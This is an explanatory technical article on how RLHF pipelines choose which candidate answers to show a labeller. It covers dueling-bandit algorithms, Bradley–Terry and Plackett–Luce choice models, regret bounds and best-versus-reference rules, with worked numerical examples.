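# Choosing which answers to show a human labeller: dueling bandits, best-versus-reference pairs and larger sets

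## What a preference query is and what counts as more options

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from comparisons instead of scores. A *labeller* (a person, or a model standing in for one) reads a prompt and two or more candidate answers and says which is best. The system uses many such judgements to estimate how good any answer is, then trains a model to give answers that do well on that estimate. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model can write far more candidate answers than anyone has time to read, so its developers need a rule for picking the few worth showing.

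Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several settings where preference queries occur. Paid labellers talk with a model and choose between two replies, and Lambert puts a smaller contract for this work at around half a million dollars. ChatGPT users sometimes get two completions side by side, and visitors to the public comparison site Arena compare replies from competing models. Many teams have an AI model do the judging.

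### One round, step by step

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a data-collection pipeline whose loop is typical:

1. Thirty open-weight language models each write an answer to the prompt. These answers are the *pool*, and its size is N, so here N = 30.
2. A reward model (a network that predicts how good an answer is) gives each answer a score and a margin of uncertainty around it.
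3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty. These are the *shown set*, and its size is K, so here K = 2.
4. The labeller says which of the two is better. Melikidze and colleagues use a large language model for this step.
5. The judgement joins the training data, and the pipeline updates the reward model before the next batch of prompts.

A *query*, or *round*, is one set of answers shown to the labeller, together with the labeller's response. Some systems skip the reward model and directly update the *policy*, which turns a prompt into an answer. The selection rules differ mostly in step 3. Some select two strong contenders, others pair the current favourite with an answer from a fixed source, and newer ones show more than two answers.

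### From rewards to choices

To learn anything from step 4, the system needs an assumption about how the labeller chooses. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,a)$, and the chance that $a$ beats another answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

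If answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, A beats B with probability 0.73 and C with probability 0.88. Adding ten to all three rewards would not change these probabilities, so comparisons within a pool cannot reveal whether the whole pool is good or bad. Lambert points out that, in practice, the winning answer may well be wrong, as long as it is less wrong than its rival.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea to a shown set of any size. The labeller picks a winner, with each answer's chance proportional to $e$ raised to its reward, then picks a winner from what remains, and carries on until nothing is left. The probability of a ranking that puts $a_1$ first, $a_2$ second and so on is the product of those choices:

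$$P(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_K \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,a_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K} e^{r(x,a_k)}}$$

For A, B and C the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.49. The reverse ranking has probability 0.02. With K = 2 the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

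Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, distinguish two ways a labeller can respond to a set of answers. In *winner-only feedback*, the labeller names only the best answer. In *ranking feedback*, the labeller orders the whole set or its top m answers. Image generators such as Midjourney collect winner-only feedback when they offer several pictures and record the one the user takes. A ranking carries more information than a winner alone, and a learner can use it whole or split it into the pairwise comparisons it implies, which number K(K−1)/2 for a full ranking of K answers. This splitting is called *rank-breaking*, and according to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), it keeps the data but loses the joint structure of the ranking.

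Rank-breaking relies on a property of the Plackett–Luce model called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds between A and B stay the same whatever else is in the shown set. Saha and Gopalan's algorithms rely on this property to combine A's wins over B from many different shown sets into one estimate. It is also probably the least believable part of the model. If a near-copy of A is added to a shown set of A and B, the formula lowers B's chance of winning from 0.27 to 0.16, yet a labeller who liked B better than A has no reason to switch because A appears twice. Near-copies are probably common when a single model writes the whole pool.

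Both models also force the answers into a single order, and a group of people need not have one. Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of three equal groups of pizza eaters. The first group likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then Hawaiian. The second prefers mushroom, Hawaiian, pepperoni, and the third Hawaiian, pepperoni, mushroom. Two thirds of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom, two thirds mushroom to Hawaiian, and two thirds Hawaiian to pepperoni, and no set of rewards can reproduce these majorities. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), explains that much of the older literature therefore starts from only a table of win probabilities, which means "best" has to be defined before a search for it can begin. RLHF research typically assumes rewards, so a best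 answer always exists.

### Rewards that are linear in known features

If every answer had its own unrelated reward, the learner would have to start afresh with each new prompt. Most of the theory avoids this by assuming that the reward is linear:

$$r(x,a) = \phi(x,a)^\top \theta^* = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x,a)\,\theta^*_i$$

Here $\phi(x,a)$ is a known list of d numbers that describes the answer, and $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of d weights. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes how to apply this to a language model by removing the last layer of a pretrained network, using the output of the remaining layers as $\phi(x,a)$, and treating the removed layer's weights as $\theta^*$. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) did roughly this with the small model Gemma 2B, where d = 2048, in the experiments for *Preference-based Reinforcement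 Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*.

The learner now has d weights to estimate, however many answers and prompts there are, and it can use a comparison on one prompt to learn about others. But each comparison gives information about the weights only along the difference between the two answers' feature lists, so comparing two answers with identical features gives none.

Das and colleagues construct a case where drawing prompts at random fails badly, with two features (d = 2) and two answers per prompt. On every prompt except one, the better answer scores 1 higher on the first feature and the same on the second. On the remaining prompt, the better answer scores 0.5 lower on the first feature and 0.87 higher on the second, and the true weights favour the second feature enough to make it better by a wide margin. A learner that draws prompts at random, with far fewer queries than prompts,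 will probably miss that prompt, put all its weight on the first feature and pick the wrong answer on the prompt it missed.

### Two ways to have more options

"More options" can mean a larger pool of candidate answers or a larger set shown to the labeller, and most confusion about whether more options help comes from failing to distinguish the two.

A developer can enlarge the pool by generating more candidates, say thirty instead of two, while the labeller still reads only two answers. The selection rule then has more pairs to choose from, with 435 in a pool of 30 and 4,950 in a pool of 100. The best answer in the pool may also improve. A larger pool takes more computing time and has more candidates to tell apart, but with linear rewards the number of unknown weights stays at d.

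Enlarging the shown set makes each query take longer to read and lets the labeller's response contain more information. A proof that larger shown sets speed up learning therefore does not apply to larger pools, or vice versa.

The notation adds to the confusion, because the dueling-bandit literature often writes K for the size of the pool. A *dueling bandit* is a sequential learning problem in which the learner picks two options and sees only which one won. The options are called "arms", after the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines from which a gambler must find the best by playing. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues have K arms to choose from and always compare two. The loss they prove for their algorithm grows in proportion to K. Lee and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error after T rounds that *shrinks* in proportion to 1/K. The two results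 don't conflict, because the first K is the size of the pool and the second is the size of the shown set.

| Work | Pool | Shown set |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | K | always 2 |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues | K | always 2 |
| Das and colleagues | K | always 2 |
| Stanford | K | 2, or q where larger |
| Melikidze and colleagues | m (N counts prompts) | always 2 |
| Saha and Gopalan | n | k |
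| Lee and colleagues | N | K |

From here on N always means the pool and K the shown set, whatever letters the original work uses.

### Regret and the suboptimality gap

Whether a selection rule is any good depends on what one charges it for. *Regret* charges it for every inferior answer it shows along the way. If $r^*$ is the best reward available and the rule shows $a_t$ and $b_t$ in round t, the regret over T rounds is

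$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{(r^*-r(a_t)) + (r^*-r(b_t))}{2}$$

With A, B and C as before, showing A with C costs 1, and showing B with C costs 1.5. Showing A with itself costs nothing and teaches nothing. Papers without rewards use win probabilities instead, charging for how far above one half the best option's chance of beating each shown option lies. Yue and colleagues read the total as the fraction of users who would have preferred the best option to the ones they got. There is also a *weak regret*, which charges only for the better of the two, so that any pair containing the best answer is free. ("Strong regret" is less stable: Yue and colleagues add the two losses, while Busa-Fekete and colleagues take the larger one.)

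The *suboptimality gap* ignores the route and looks only at the policy $\hat\pi$ that the learner ends up with:

$$\text{gap}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, r(x,\pi^*(x)) - r(x,\hat\pi(x)) \,\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ picks the best answer to every prompt and the average runs over prompts.

Regret is the right measure when the people making the comparisons are also the users. Yue and colleagues give the example of a search engine newly installed at a company, which must find out which of its built-in ranking methods works best there. It learns from the clicks of employees searching for things, so every poor method it tries wastes their time. In paid labelling, a labeller reading a bad answer harms nobody and the developer wants the best model at the end, so the gap is the right measure. Side-by-side replies in a consumer chatbot fall in between, because the user wants a good answer and the company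 wants the data.

The choice of measure changes which queries are worth making. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that cumulative regret gives no guarantee about the last policy. In each round, their algorithm draws a random guess at the reward weights and acts on it. It centres the guess on its current estimate to keep regret low, or on zero to get a good final policy. Centring on zero makes it explore without regard to which options currently look good. Bandit theorists call this second task *pure exploration* because poor choices before the last round add nothing to the final loss, as *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) explains in its discussion of regret.

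The two goals still overlap. Yue and colleagues first search for the best option and then compare it with itself for the remaining rounds, so a faster search also means less regret. But they warn that the searches that are most efficient when every comparison counts the same do badly on regret, because they make too many comparisons involving options far from the best.

Two details of the gap matter when comparing results. First, Das and colleagues measure it on the worst prompt instead of averaging over prompts. In their two-feature example with 1,000 prompts and 50 random queries, the learner gets the one odd prompt wrong with probability at least 0.9. The loss on that prompt is 6.9, large enough that a labeller would pick the right answer 999 times in 1,000, but averaged over all the prompts it is only 0.007. Second, the gap is relative to the best answer in the pool. If A is added to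 a pool that held only B and C, the gap of a policy that keeps choosing B rises from 0 to 1, though its answers are as good as before.

### Cost per query and cost per answer read

The theorems are mostly about the number of rounds. Saha and Gopalan, for instance, measure how many rounds a learner needs to identify a near-best option with high confidence, and a round counts once whether the labeller looked at two options or twenty. Anyone who pays labellers for their time will care more about how many answers the labellers read.

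Melikidze and colleagues list that number for each rule they test. It is two per prompt for a random pair and for all the dueling-bandit rules. The method behind the earlier UltraFeedback dataset needs four, because the judge scores four random answers before the pair is formed. A rule that pairs the best answer in the pool with the worst requires the judge to read all thirty. A rule that pairs a small model's answer with a large model's, and assumes the large model's answer is better, needs none.

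Measuring the budget in answers read can change which K looks best. A budget of 1,000 answers covers 500 pairs or 200 sets of five. With winner-only feedback, the pairs yield 500 judgements and the sets yield 200. With full rankings, each set of five implies ten comparisons, so the sets yield 2,000 comparisons and the pairs yield 500. However, the ten comparisons from one ranking overlap, so they provide less information than ten separate duels. Counting answers read also leaves out the extra thought it takes to put five answers in order rather than pick one of two.

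## How dueling-bandit algorithms choose a pair

*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) posed the dueling-bandit problem for search engines. Earlier research had found that users' behaviour reliably shows which of two sets of results they prefer, so a learner could improve a search engine from comparisons alone. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added a *context*, which is information the learner sees before it picks a pair and can change which option is best. In RLHF, the context is the prompt.

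An ordinary bandit algorithm plays one option and sees its reward. Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, explains why such an algorithm fails if it treats each pair as an option and a win for the answer listed first as the reward. The pair with the highest win rate is the best answer followed by the worst. If their rewards are 1 and −1, the best answer wins 88% of the time, and an algorithm that maximizes wins will keep showing that pair forever, at a regret of 1 per round. To keep regret low, a learner must eventually show the best answer against itself or a near-equal, where it wins only about half the time.

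### What "best" means when preferences run in circles

The natural definition of the best option is the *Condorcet winner*, which beats every other option more than half the time. The three pizzas have no Condorcet winner, because each loses to one of the others. Two weaker definitions always produce a winner. The *Copeland winner* is the option that beats the most others. All three pizzas tie as Copeland winners, because each beats exactly one other. The *Borda winner* is the option with the highest average win rate against the rest.

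These definitions can disagree even when a Condorcet winner exists. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, construct an extreme case in which option 1 beats every rival 50.1% of the time, while option 2 loses narrowly to option 1 and always beats the others. Option 1 is the Condorcet and Copeland winner. With a pool of 30 options, however, option 2 has an average win rate of 98%, against 50.1% for option 1, so option 2 is the Borda winner. Wu and Liu concede in a footnote that option 2 may be the more appropriate choice.

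Dudík and colleagues propose a *von Neumann winner*, a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy. Picking one of the three pizzas at random is one such policy, since any fixed pizza beats it exactly half the time. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) sets up a related game in which one player chooses a policy to win comparisons and the other chooses a policy to prevent that, with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. The game has a single equilibrium, where both players choose the same policy.

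Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer with the highest reward is the winner by all three definitions, so the differences between them don't matter. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) note that most algorithms that start from only a table of win probabilities instead need the table to have certain properties. Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, relaxed one of these requirements by letting the sizes of preferences violate transitivity. For example, A might beat B 90% of the time and B beat C 90% of the time, while A beats C only 60% of the time.

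### The most uncertain pair

Melikidze and colleagues run three dueling-bandit rules on the same inputs, which makes the rules easy to compare. Take a pool of four answers with these estimates and margins of error:

| Answer | Estimate | Margin | Plausible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.1 | −1.1 to −0.9 |

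Write $\underline{r}$ for the bottom of an answer's range, $\overline{r}$ for the top and $s$ for the logistic function. The chance that answer $j$ beats answer $k$ is then somewhere between

$$\underline{p}(j \succ k) = s(\underline{r}_j - \overline{r}_k) \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{p}(j \succ k) = s(\overline{r}_j - \underline{r}_k)$$

The rule called InfoMax picks the pair for which this interval is widest:

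| Pair | Lowest chance that the answer named first wins | Highest | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| A, C | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| A, D | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| B, C | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| B, D | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| C, D | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.27 |

InfoMax picks B and C. It leaves out A, the current favourite, because the learner's estimate of A's reward is already fairly precise. The estimated rewards affect the choice only through the logistic curve, which flattens when two answers are far apart and so narrows the interval.

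Melikidze and colleagues take this rule from Saha, who calls it Maximum-Informative-Pair, but Saha's version discards any answer that cannot be the best one before looking for the widest interval. In this example it discards only D and still chooses B and C. Suppose the pool also contains an answer E with an estimate of −1.0 and a margin of 1.5. E's reward is at most 0.5 and A's is at least 0.8, so E can't be the best. InfoMax without the filter would pick C and E, with a width of 0.67, while Saha's version discards E and shows the labeller B and C. The filter makes a regret guarantee possible, because without it the rule could keep showing bad answers for as long as it remained uncertain how bad they were.

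Saha also measures uncertainty differently. With linear rewards, what matters is how far past queries have explored the direction in which two answers differ. Let $z_t$ be the difference between the feature lists of the two answers shown in round $t$. The learner keeps a matrix

$$V = \sum_t z_t z_t^\top$$

and the uncertainty of a new pair with difference $z$ is $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}$. Suppose there are two features, and the learner has made 100 comparisons between answers that differ by 1 on the first feature only and 4 between answers that differ by 1 on the second only. A new pair that differs by 1 on the first feature has uncertainty 1/√100 = 0.1, and a pair that differs by 1 on the second has uncertainty 1/√4 = 0.5.

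Two near-copies have almost no uncertainty by this measure, even if the learner's estimates of their individual quality are very uncertain. Adding the two answers' separate margins, as in the four-answer example, ignores their similarity, so two near-copies with wide margins can look like the most informative pair in the pool. This could be a problem in pools where many answers are similar.

### Two random draws

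*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, draws a random guess at the truth from everything the learner currently considers plausible and then acts as if the guess were correct. An option that might be the best gets picked about as often as it is likely to be the best. Wu and Liu adapted this to pairs in Double Thompson Sampling. Their learner has no reward model. For each pair of options it records how often each has won, and it turns the record into a probability distribution over the true win rate. Three wins and one loss give a distribution centred near two thirds, while a pair with no record could have any win rate from 0 to 1. Each round then goes as follows:

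1. For each option, count how many rivals it could still plausibly beat, and keep only the options with the highest count.
2. Draw a random win rate for every pair. The remaining option that beats the most rivals in this draw becomes the first candidate.
3. Draw fresh win rates for every option against the first candidate. Skip any option that almost certainly beats it, since comparing them would teach little.
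4. Show the first candidate together with the option that has the highest win rate in the new draw. The first candidate is itself eligible, with a win rate fixed at one half.

Step 4 lets the learner stop exploring by pairing the first candidate with itself when no rival looks more likely than not to beat it. But the learner can get stuck comparing a mediocre option with itself, or keep choosing the wrong favourite. Wu and Liu's 50.1% case shows how a wrong favourite can persist. Option 2 beats nearly every other option, so in a random draw it will usually beat more rivals than option 1 does. Without step 1, it could remain the first candidate for a very long time. Step 1 makes the learner compare the two often enough to be confident that option 2 loses, and then drop it.

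The version that Melikidze and colleagues use is simpler. It draws a reward for each answer uniformly from that answer's range and picks the answer with the highest draw. Then it redraws until a different answer has the highest draw. For the four answers above, A has the highest draw 56% of the time, B 28% and C 16%. D never does, because its whole range is below the others. The labeller sees A and B about 58% of the time, A and C just over 30%, and B and C about 12%. D can appear only if the program reaches its limit on redraws and picks the second answer at random.

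This version never pairs an answer with itself. That makes sense for collecting training data, since a self-comparison would waste a query, but it also means that regret can't fall to zero.

### A favourite and its strongest rival

*Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) proposes a rule that chooses the two answers jointly, as moves in a game between a Leader and a Follower. The Leader tries to maximise the lowest plausible chance that its answer wins, and the Follower tries to minimise it. The rule is called MaxMinLCB because it maximises a minimum of lower confidence bounds.

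In the four-answer example:

1. A's lowest plausible chance of winning is 0.40 against B, 0.38 against C and 0.85 against D, so its worst case is 0.38.
2. B's worst case is 0.33, also against C.
3. C's worst case is 0.18, against either A or B, whose ranges have the same top.
4. D's worst case is 0.08, against C.
5. A has the best worst case, so the Leader plays A. The Follower plays the answer that produces that worst case, C.

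The labeller sees A, the safe choice (the Leader), and C, which is chosen for exploration (the Follower). C has a lower estimate than B, but its wide margin of uncertainty makes it the answer most likely to beat A.

If the learner knew every reward exactly, both players would choose the best answer and the value of the game would be 0.5. With uncertainty the value is never above 0.5, because the Follower can always copy the Leader. The value rises towards 0.5 as the margins shrink, and once A is certain to beat every rival, the Follower's best move is to choose A too. Pásztor and colleagues, like Saha, first discard the answers that can't be the best. They suspect that their algorithm doesn't need this filter, and they ran some experiments without it.

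The game also handles cyclic preferences sensibly. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the Leader–Follower idea to training a policy and finds that the Leader settles on the least exploitable option while the Follower moves around the cycle. Suppose the pizza eaters who like pepperoni best grow to 40% of the total and the other two groups shrink to 30% each. Then 60% of people prefer Hawaiian to pepperoni, 70% prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and 70% prefer mushroom to Hawaiian. The Leader picks pepperoni because its worst defeat is the narrowest.

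Pásztor and colleagues compared six rules on seven standard test functions and a restaurant recommendation task built from Yelp reviews. All six computed margins the same way, and each ran 20 times for 2,000 rounds. MaxMinLCB had the lowest regret on four of the eight problems. On the Yelp task, its regret was 175, compared with 199 for MultiSBM, which came second, and 409 for Saha's most-uncertain-pair rule. The gap between the first two is about the size of the error bars, and MultiSBM did better on all three of the smoother test functions. The evidence for MaxMinLCB over MultiSBM is therefore modest, and strongest where the reward function has many local peaks.

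Saha's rule had the highest or joint-highest regret on seven of the eight problems. That is weak evidence against using it to collect training data, because regret penalises the exploration the rule is designed to do. The results don't include how good the final choice was.

All the rules in that comparison except Saha's rule and MaxMinLCB pick one answer on its own and then choose a partner for it. MultiSBM takes the first answer from the recent history, while RUCB draws it at random from those that could still be the best. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network as the reward model and first takes the answer with the highest estimate. It then adds the answer with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the estimate plus a margin for how much the two might differ. In the four-answer example this gives A and C, the same pair as MaxMinLCB. Best-versus-reference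 rules draw one of the two answers from a fixed policy.

### How regret grows with the pool

If the options have nothing in common, every extra option adds to the regret. The learner has to compare each rival with the favourite until it can rule the rival out, and comparisons with one rival give no information about the others. Suppose a rival beats the favourite 40% of the time and the learner runs for 100,000 rounds. The main term in Wu and Liu's bound allows about 570 comparisons between those two. For a pool of 30 options with 29 such rivals, the total is about 16,500 comparisons for one prompt.

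For a pool of this kind with a Condorcet winner, Wu and Liu prove that regret grows at most as N log T + N² log log T. If there is only a Copeland winner, their general bound is N² log T. The extra factor of N arises because the learner may have to compare many pairs to find out which option beats the most others, whereas a Condorcet winner has only to beat each rival. (Wu and Liu count regret in Copeland scores, the share of rivals that an option beats, so their bounds are not in the same units as bounds on reward.)

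With linear rewards, the pool size nearly disappears. Saha proves this for the most-uncertain-pair rule, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The estimated weights are close to the true ones. The distance, measured so that well-explored directions count for more, is at most a constant times √d.
2. Both of the answers shown have passed the filter, and no pair of surviving answers is more uncertain than the one shown. So neither answer can trail the best by more than a constant times √d times that pair's uncertainty.
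3. Each query shrinks the uncertainty in the direction that it explores. There are only d independent directions, so the uncertainties of the shown pairs, added up over T rounds, come to at most about √(dT).
4. Multiplying √d by √(dT) gives a regret of d√T, up to logarithms.

The regret doesn't depend on N because the margin in step 1 holds in every direction at once, including for answers that nobody has written yet. A second algorithm by Saha, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel, needs its margins to hold only for the answers in the pool. It works in stages of increasing precision. If it hasn't measured some pair precisely enough for the current stage, it shows that pair. Otherwise it eliminates the answers that lose to some rival and moves to the next stage. Once it has measured every surviving pair to the final precision, it shows the answer with the highest estimate and its strongest challenger.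 Because the margins cover only the pool, the √d in step 1 becomes the square root of a logarithm that contains N, and the regret is about √(dT log N).

For 100,000 rounds and a 5% chance of error, increasing the pool from 30 to 30,000 answers widens this second algorithm's margins by about 17%. Saha also proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(dT), so the dependence on d and T is optimal apart from logarithmic factors. In practice, however, Saha found that the most-uncertain-pair rule often did better than the algorithm with the better bound.

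| Work | What it assumes about the options | Regret after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | unrelated, with transitive preferences | N log T |
| Wu and Liu | unrelated, Condorcet winner | N log T + N² log log T |
| Wu and Liu | unrelated, Copeland winner | N² log T |
| Saha, most uncertain pair | linear in d features | d√T |
| Saha, stagewise | linear in d features | √(dT log N) |
| Pásztor and colleagues | similar options have similar rewards | γ√T |
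| Verma and colleagues | a very wide neural network fits the rewards | d̃√T |

The log T bounds grow more slowly than the √T bounds, but they contain a hidden factor that becomes very large when two options are nearly equal. The √T bounds hold however close the options are. Without any structure, the comparable rate is about √(NT), so the linear assumption doesn't help for a single prompt with 30 answers and 2,048 features. It helps when there are many prompts. With 10,000 prompts and 30 answers each, the learner has to estimate 2,048 weights instead of 300,000 unrelated rewards.

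The last two rows need careful reading. Pásztor and colleagues replace d with γ, the *information gain*, which measures how much T queries could reveal about a function of the assumed smoothness. For Matérn functions, a common family, γ grows as $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, where d is now the number of input dimensions and ν is larger for smoother functions. Regret of γ√T grows more slowly than T only if ν is greater than d/2. The restaurants in the Yelp experiment have 32 dimensions, so ν would have to be above 16, which is extremely smooth. MaxMinLCB did well there anyway, but this bound probably doesn't explain why.

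Verma and colleagues calculate an *effective dimension* d̃ from every possible pair of options in every round. They expect it to be larger than the equivalent for ordinary bandits because there are more pairs than options. The pool size doesn't appear explicitly in their bound, but it can still affect the bound through d̃.

### What replaces the dependence on N

The first drawback of a bound without N is that it depends on the assumed structure being right. Pásztor and colleagues include a test with direct yes-or-no feedback in which one algorithm assumes linear rewards but the true function is far from linear. That algorithm's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so it never settled on the best option.

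The learner must also search for its pair, and a pool of 10,000 answers contains about 50 million pairs. With 30 answers, the search takes very little time compared with writing the answers. It gets hard when the set of options is very large or continuous. Pásztor and colleagues note that Leader–Follower problems are NP-hard in general, even with linear functions, although good approximate methods exist. Rules that pick the favourite first, like the one by Verma and colleagues, need only two passes through the pool.

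The table leaves out a constant that comes from the shape of the logistic curve. When one answer is much better than another, the curve is nearly flat, so a comparison gives little information about how much better it is. An answer that leads by 9 wins 99.988% of the time and one that leads by 10 wins 99.995% of the time, a difference too small to detect with a realistic number of queries. The proofs assume the worst case and divide by κ, the slope of the curve at the flattest point that the rewards allow. 1/κ is about 10 for reward differences of up to 2, 150 for differences of up to 5, and 22,000 for differences of up to 10. It grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

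Saha's regret bounds are proportional to 1/κ, and the stagewise algorithm also begins with a random-pair phase whose length grows with 1/κ⁴. With 2,048 features, that phase would take more than ten trillion pairs even if the curve were at its steepest everywhere. The theorems therefore show what regret depends on, but they are no use for working out how many labels to buy.

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, face the same difficulty when the labeller compares whole sequences of actions. Their regret bound grows as √T and polynomially in 1/κ, with factors for the length of the sequence and the complexity of the learner's function class. They put 1/κ at 2 for the logistic curve, which looks like a mistake. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, so 1/κ is at least 4, and it grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Their analysis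 suggests a simple way to choose a pair, which is to take one sequence from the newest policy and one from an older policy.

The dependence on κ seems to be a weakness of the proofs more than of the rules. A good rule soon stops showing pairs whose rewards differ greatly, and the logistic curve is near its steepest when the rewards are close. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, 2026) gives regret bounds without the unfavourable dependence on κ, for general classes of reward function, not just linear ones. Its analysis uses a new complexity measure that accounts for the shape of the logistic curve. Ben Yahmed concludes that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly, contrary to what earlier results suggested.

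### Deciding whether to ask at all

Some algorithms also skip queries that are likely to provide little information. AURORA (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023, *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*) keeps every reward function that still fits the data reasonably well and lists the answers that at least one of those functions ranks first. If the list has one entry, AURORA uses that answer without querying the labeller. In the four-answer example the list would be A, B and C, so it would query. While its estimated regret is small, it draws the pair at random from the list, and afterwards it favours the answers that look better. APPO (Ji, He and Gu, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*) draws one answer uniformly at random from the pool and pairs it with the answer that has the highest optimistic estimate of its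 lead over the first. It queries the labeller only if the uncertainty of the pair is above a threshold. Both algorithms need a number of queries that depends on d²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the best answer and any worse one on any prompt (for AURORA, d is a more general measure of complexity). If d is 32 and Δ is 0.1, that is about 100,000 queries, before constants and logarithms, however long the system runs.

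Ji and colleagues stress that their regret bound, d²/Δ, doesn't depend on the size of the pool, whereas Sekhari and colleagues' does. But APPO's regret counts only one of the two answers, so the randomly drawn one adds nothing to it, however bad that answer is. And Δ, the gap between the best two answers, is likely to shrink as the pool grows. If the rewards of N answers are spread evenly over a fixed range, Δ is proportional to 1/N, and the bound on queries grows with N². A single near-copy of the best answer can make the bound very large, although confusing those two answers would do almost no harm. On a language model, Ji and colleagues' practical version used about half as many preference labels as standard training and scored 0.35 percentage points higher on a set of benchmarks. For the pairs it didn't send to labellers, it trained on its own predictions.

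### One query, at most one bit

Whatever rule chooses the pair, the labeller can give only two responses, so each query yields at most one bit of information. Finding the best of N answers, when any of them could be the best, takes log₂ N bits. If every response yields a full bit, that is about 5 queries for a pool of 30, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million.

Real responses yield far less. As a rough illustration, suppose that the true win probability of each pair in the four-answer example is equally likely to be at either end of its interval. Showing B and C, the most uncertain pair, then yields about 0.18 bits on average, while showing A and D yields 0.007, because the learner already knows that A will usually win. Responses also yield little when two answers are close. If the learner knows only that A and B are 0.1 apart and not which is ahead, the better one wins 52.5% of the time, so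 each response gives less than 0.002 bits about which is better, and finding out takes hundreds of queries.

A larger pool can help by offering a pair whose outcome is more uncertain, or whose answers differ more in their features, than any pair in the smaller pool. In the four-answer example, that could raise the information from the comparison from 0.18 bits towards the maximum of 1 bit. The maximum stays at 1 bit because the labeller judges only the two answers the rule selects.

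## Comparing the current best answer with a reference answer

*Best-versus-reference* rules choose only one of the two answers carefully. They show the labeller the answer currently estimated best, together with one drawn from a *reference policy*, which is a fixed source of answers such as the model before preference training or a uniform random choice from the pool. In the four-answer example, such a rule pairs A with another answer chosen at random. These rules don't search over pairs, and the simplest ones don't compute a margin of uncertainty.

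The rule attracts theorists because a fixed opponent makes a comparison behave like an ordinary reward. Take answers A, B and C with rewards 2, 1 and 0. A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time, so a learner that only counted wins against changing opponents could rate A and B as equals. If both always face C, A wins 88% of the time and B 73%, and the win rates come out in the same order as the rewards. The same is true if the opponent is a random draw from a fixed policy. The learner also can't inflate its win rate by picking weak opponents, since it doesn't pick them. (If the reference is weak, though, the labeller ends up seeing much the same lopsided pairs.)

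### From duels to ordinary rewards

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, built an algorithm called Doubler on this idea. They assume a linear labeller instead of a logistic one. If the left option is worth $u$ and the right option $v$, both between 0 and 1, the right one wins with probability $(1+v-u)/2$. Doubler works in epochs:

1. Start with a list that contains one arbitrary option.
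2. In epoch $i$, which lasts $2^i$ rounds, draw the left option at random from the list. Let an ordinary bandit algorithm choose the right option, and give it a reward of 1 if the right option wins and 0 if it loses.
3. At the end of the epoch, replace the list with everything the bandit algorithm played during it. Reset the bandit algorithm and start the next epoch.

Within an epoch the left side has a fixed average value $m$, so an option with value $v$ wins with probability $(1+v-m)/2$. An extra 0.1 of value raises any option's win rate by five percentage points, so the bandit algorithm can treat wins as noisy rewards.

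The list has to change because Ailon and colleagues count regret for both options. If the left side stayed at its arbitrary starting point, it would add the same regret in every round. With the update, the left side's regret per round matches the right side's in the previous epoch. The new epoch is twice as long, so the left side's total regret is about twice what the right side's was. A bandit algorithm with regret of $c\log T$ gives Doubler a regret of at most $c\log^2 T$. The extra logarithm appears because Doubler restarts the bandit algorithm in every epoch, and the number of epochs grows logarithmically with $T$ (16 for 100,000 rounds). If the bandit algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, Doubler adds only a constant factor.

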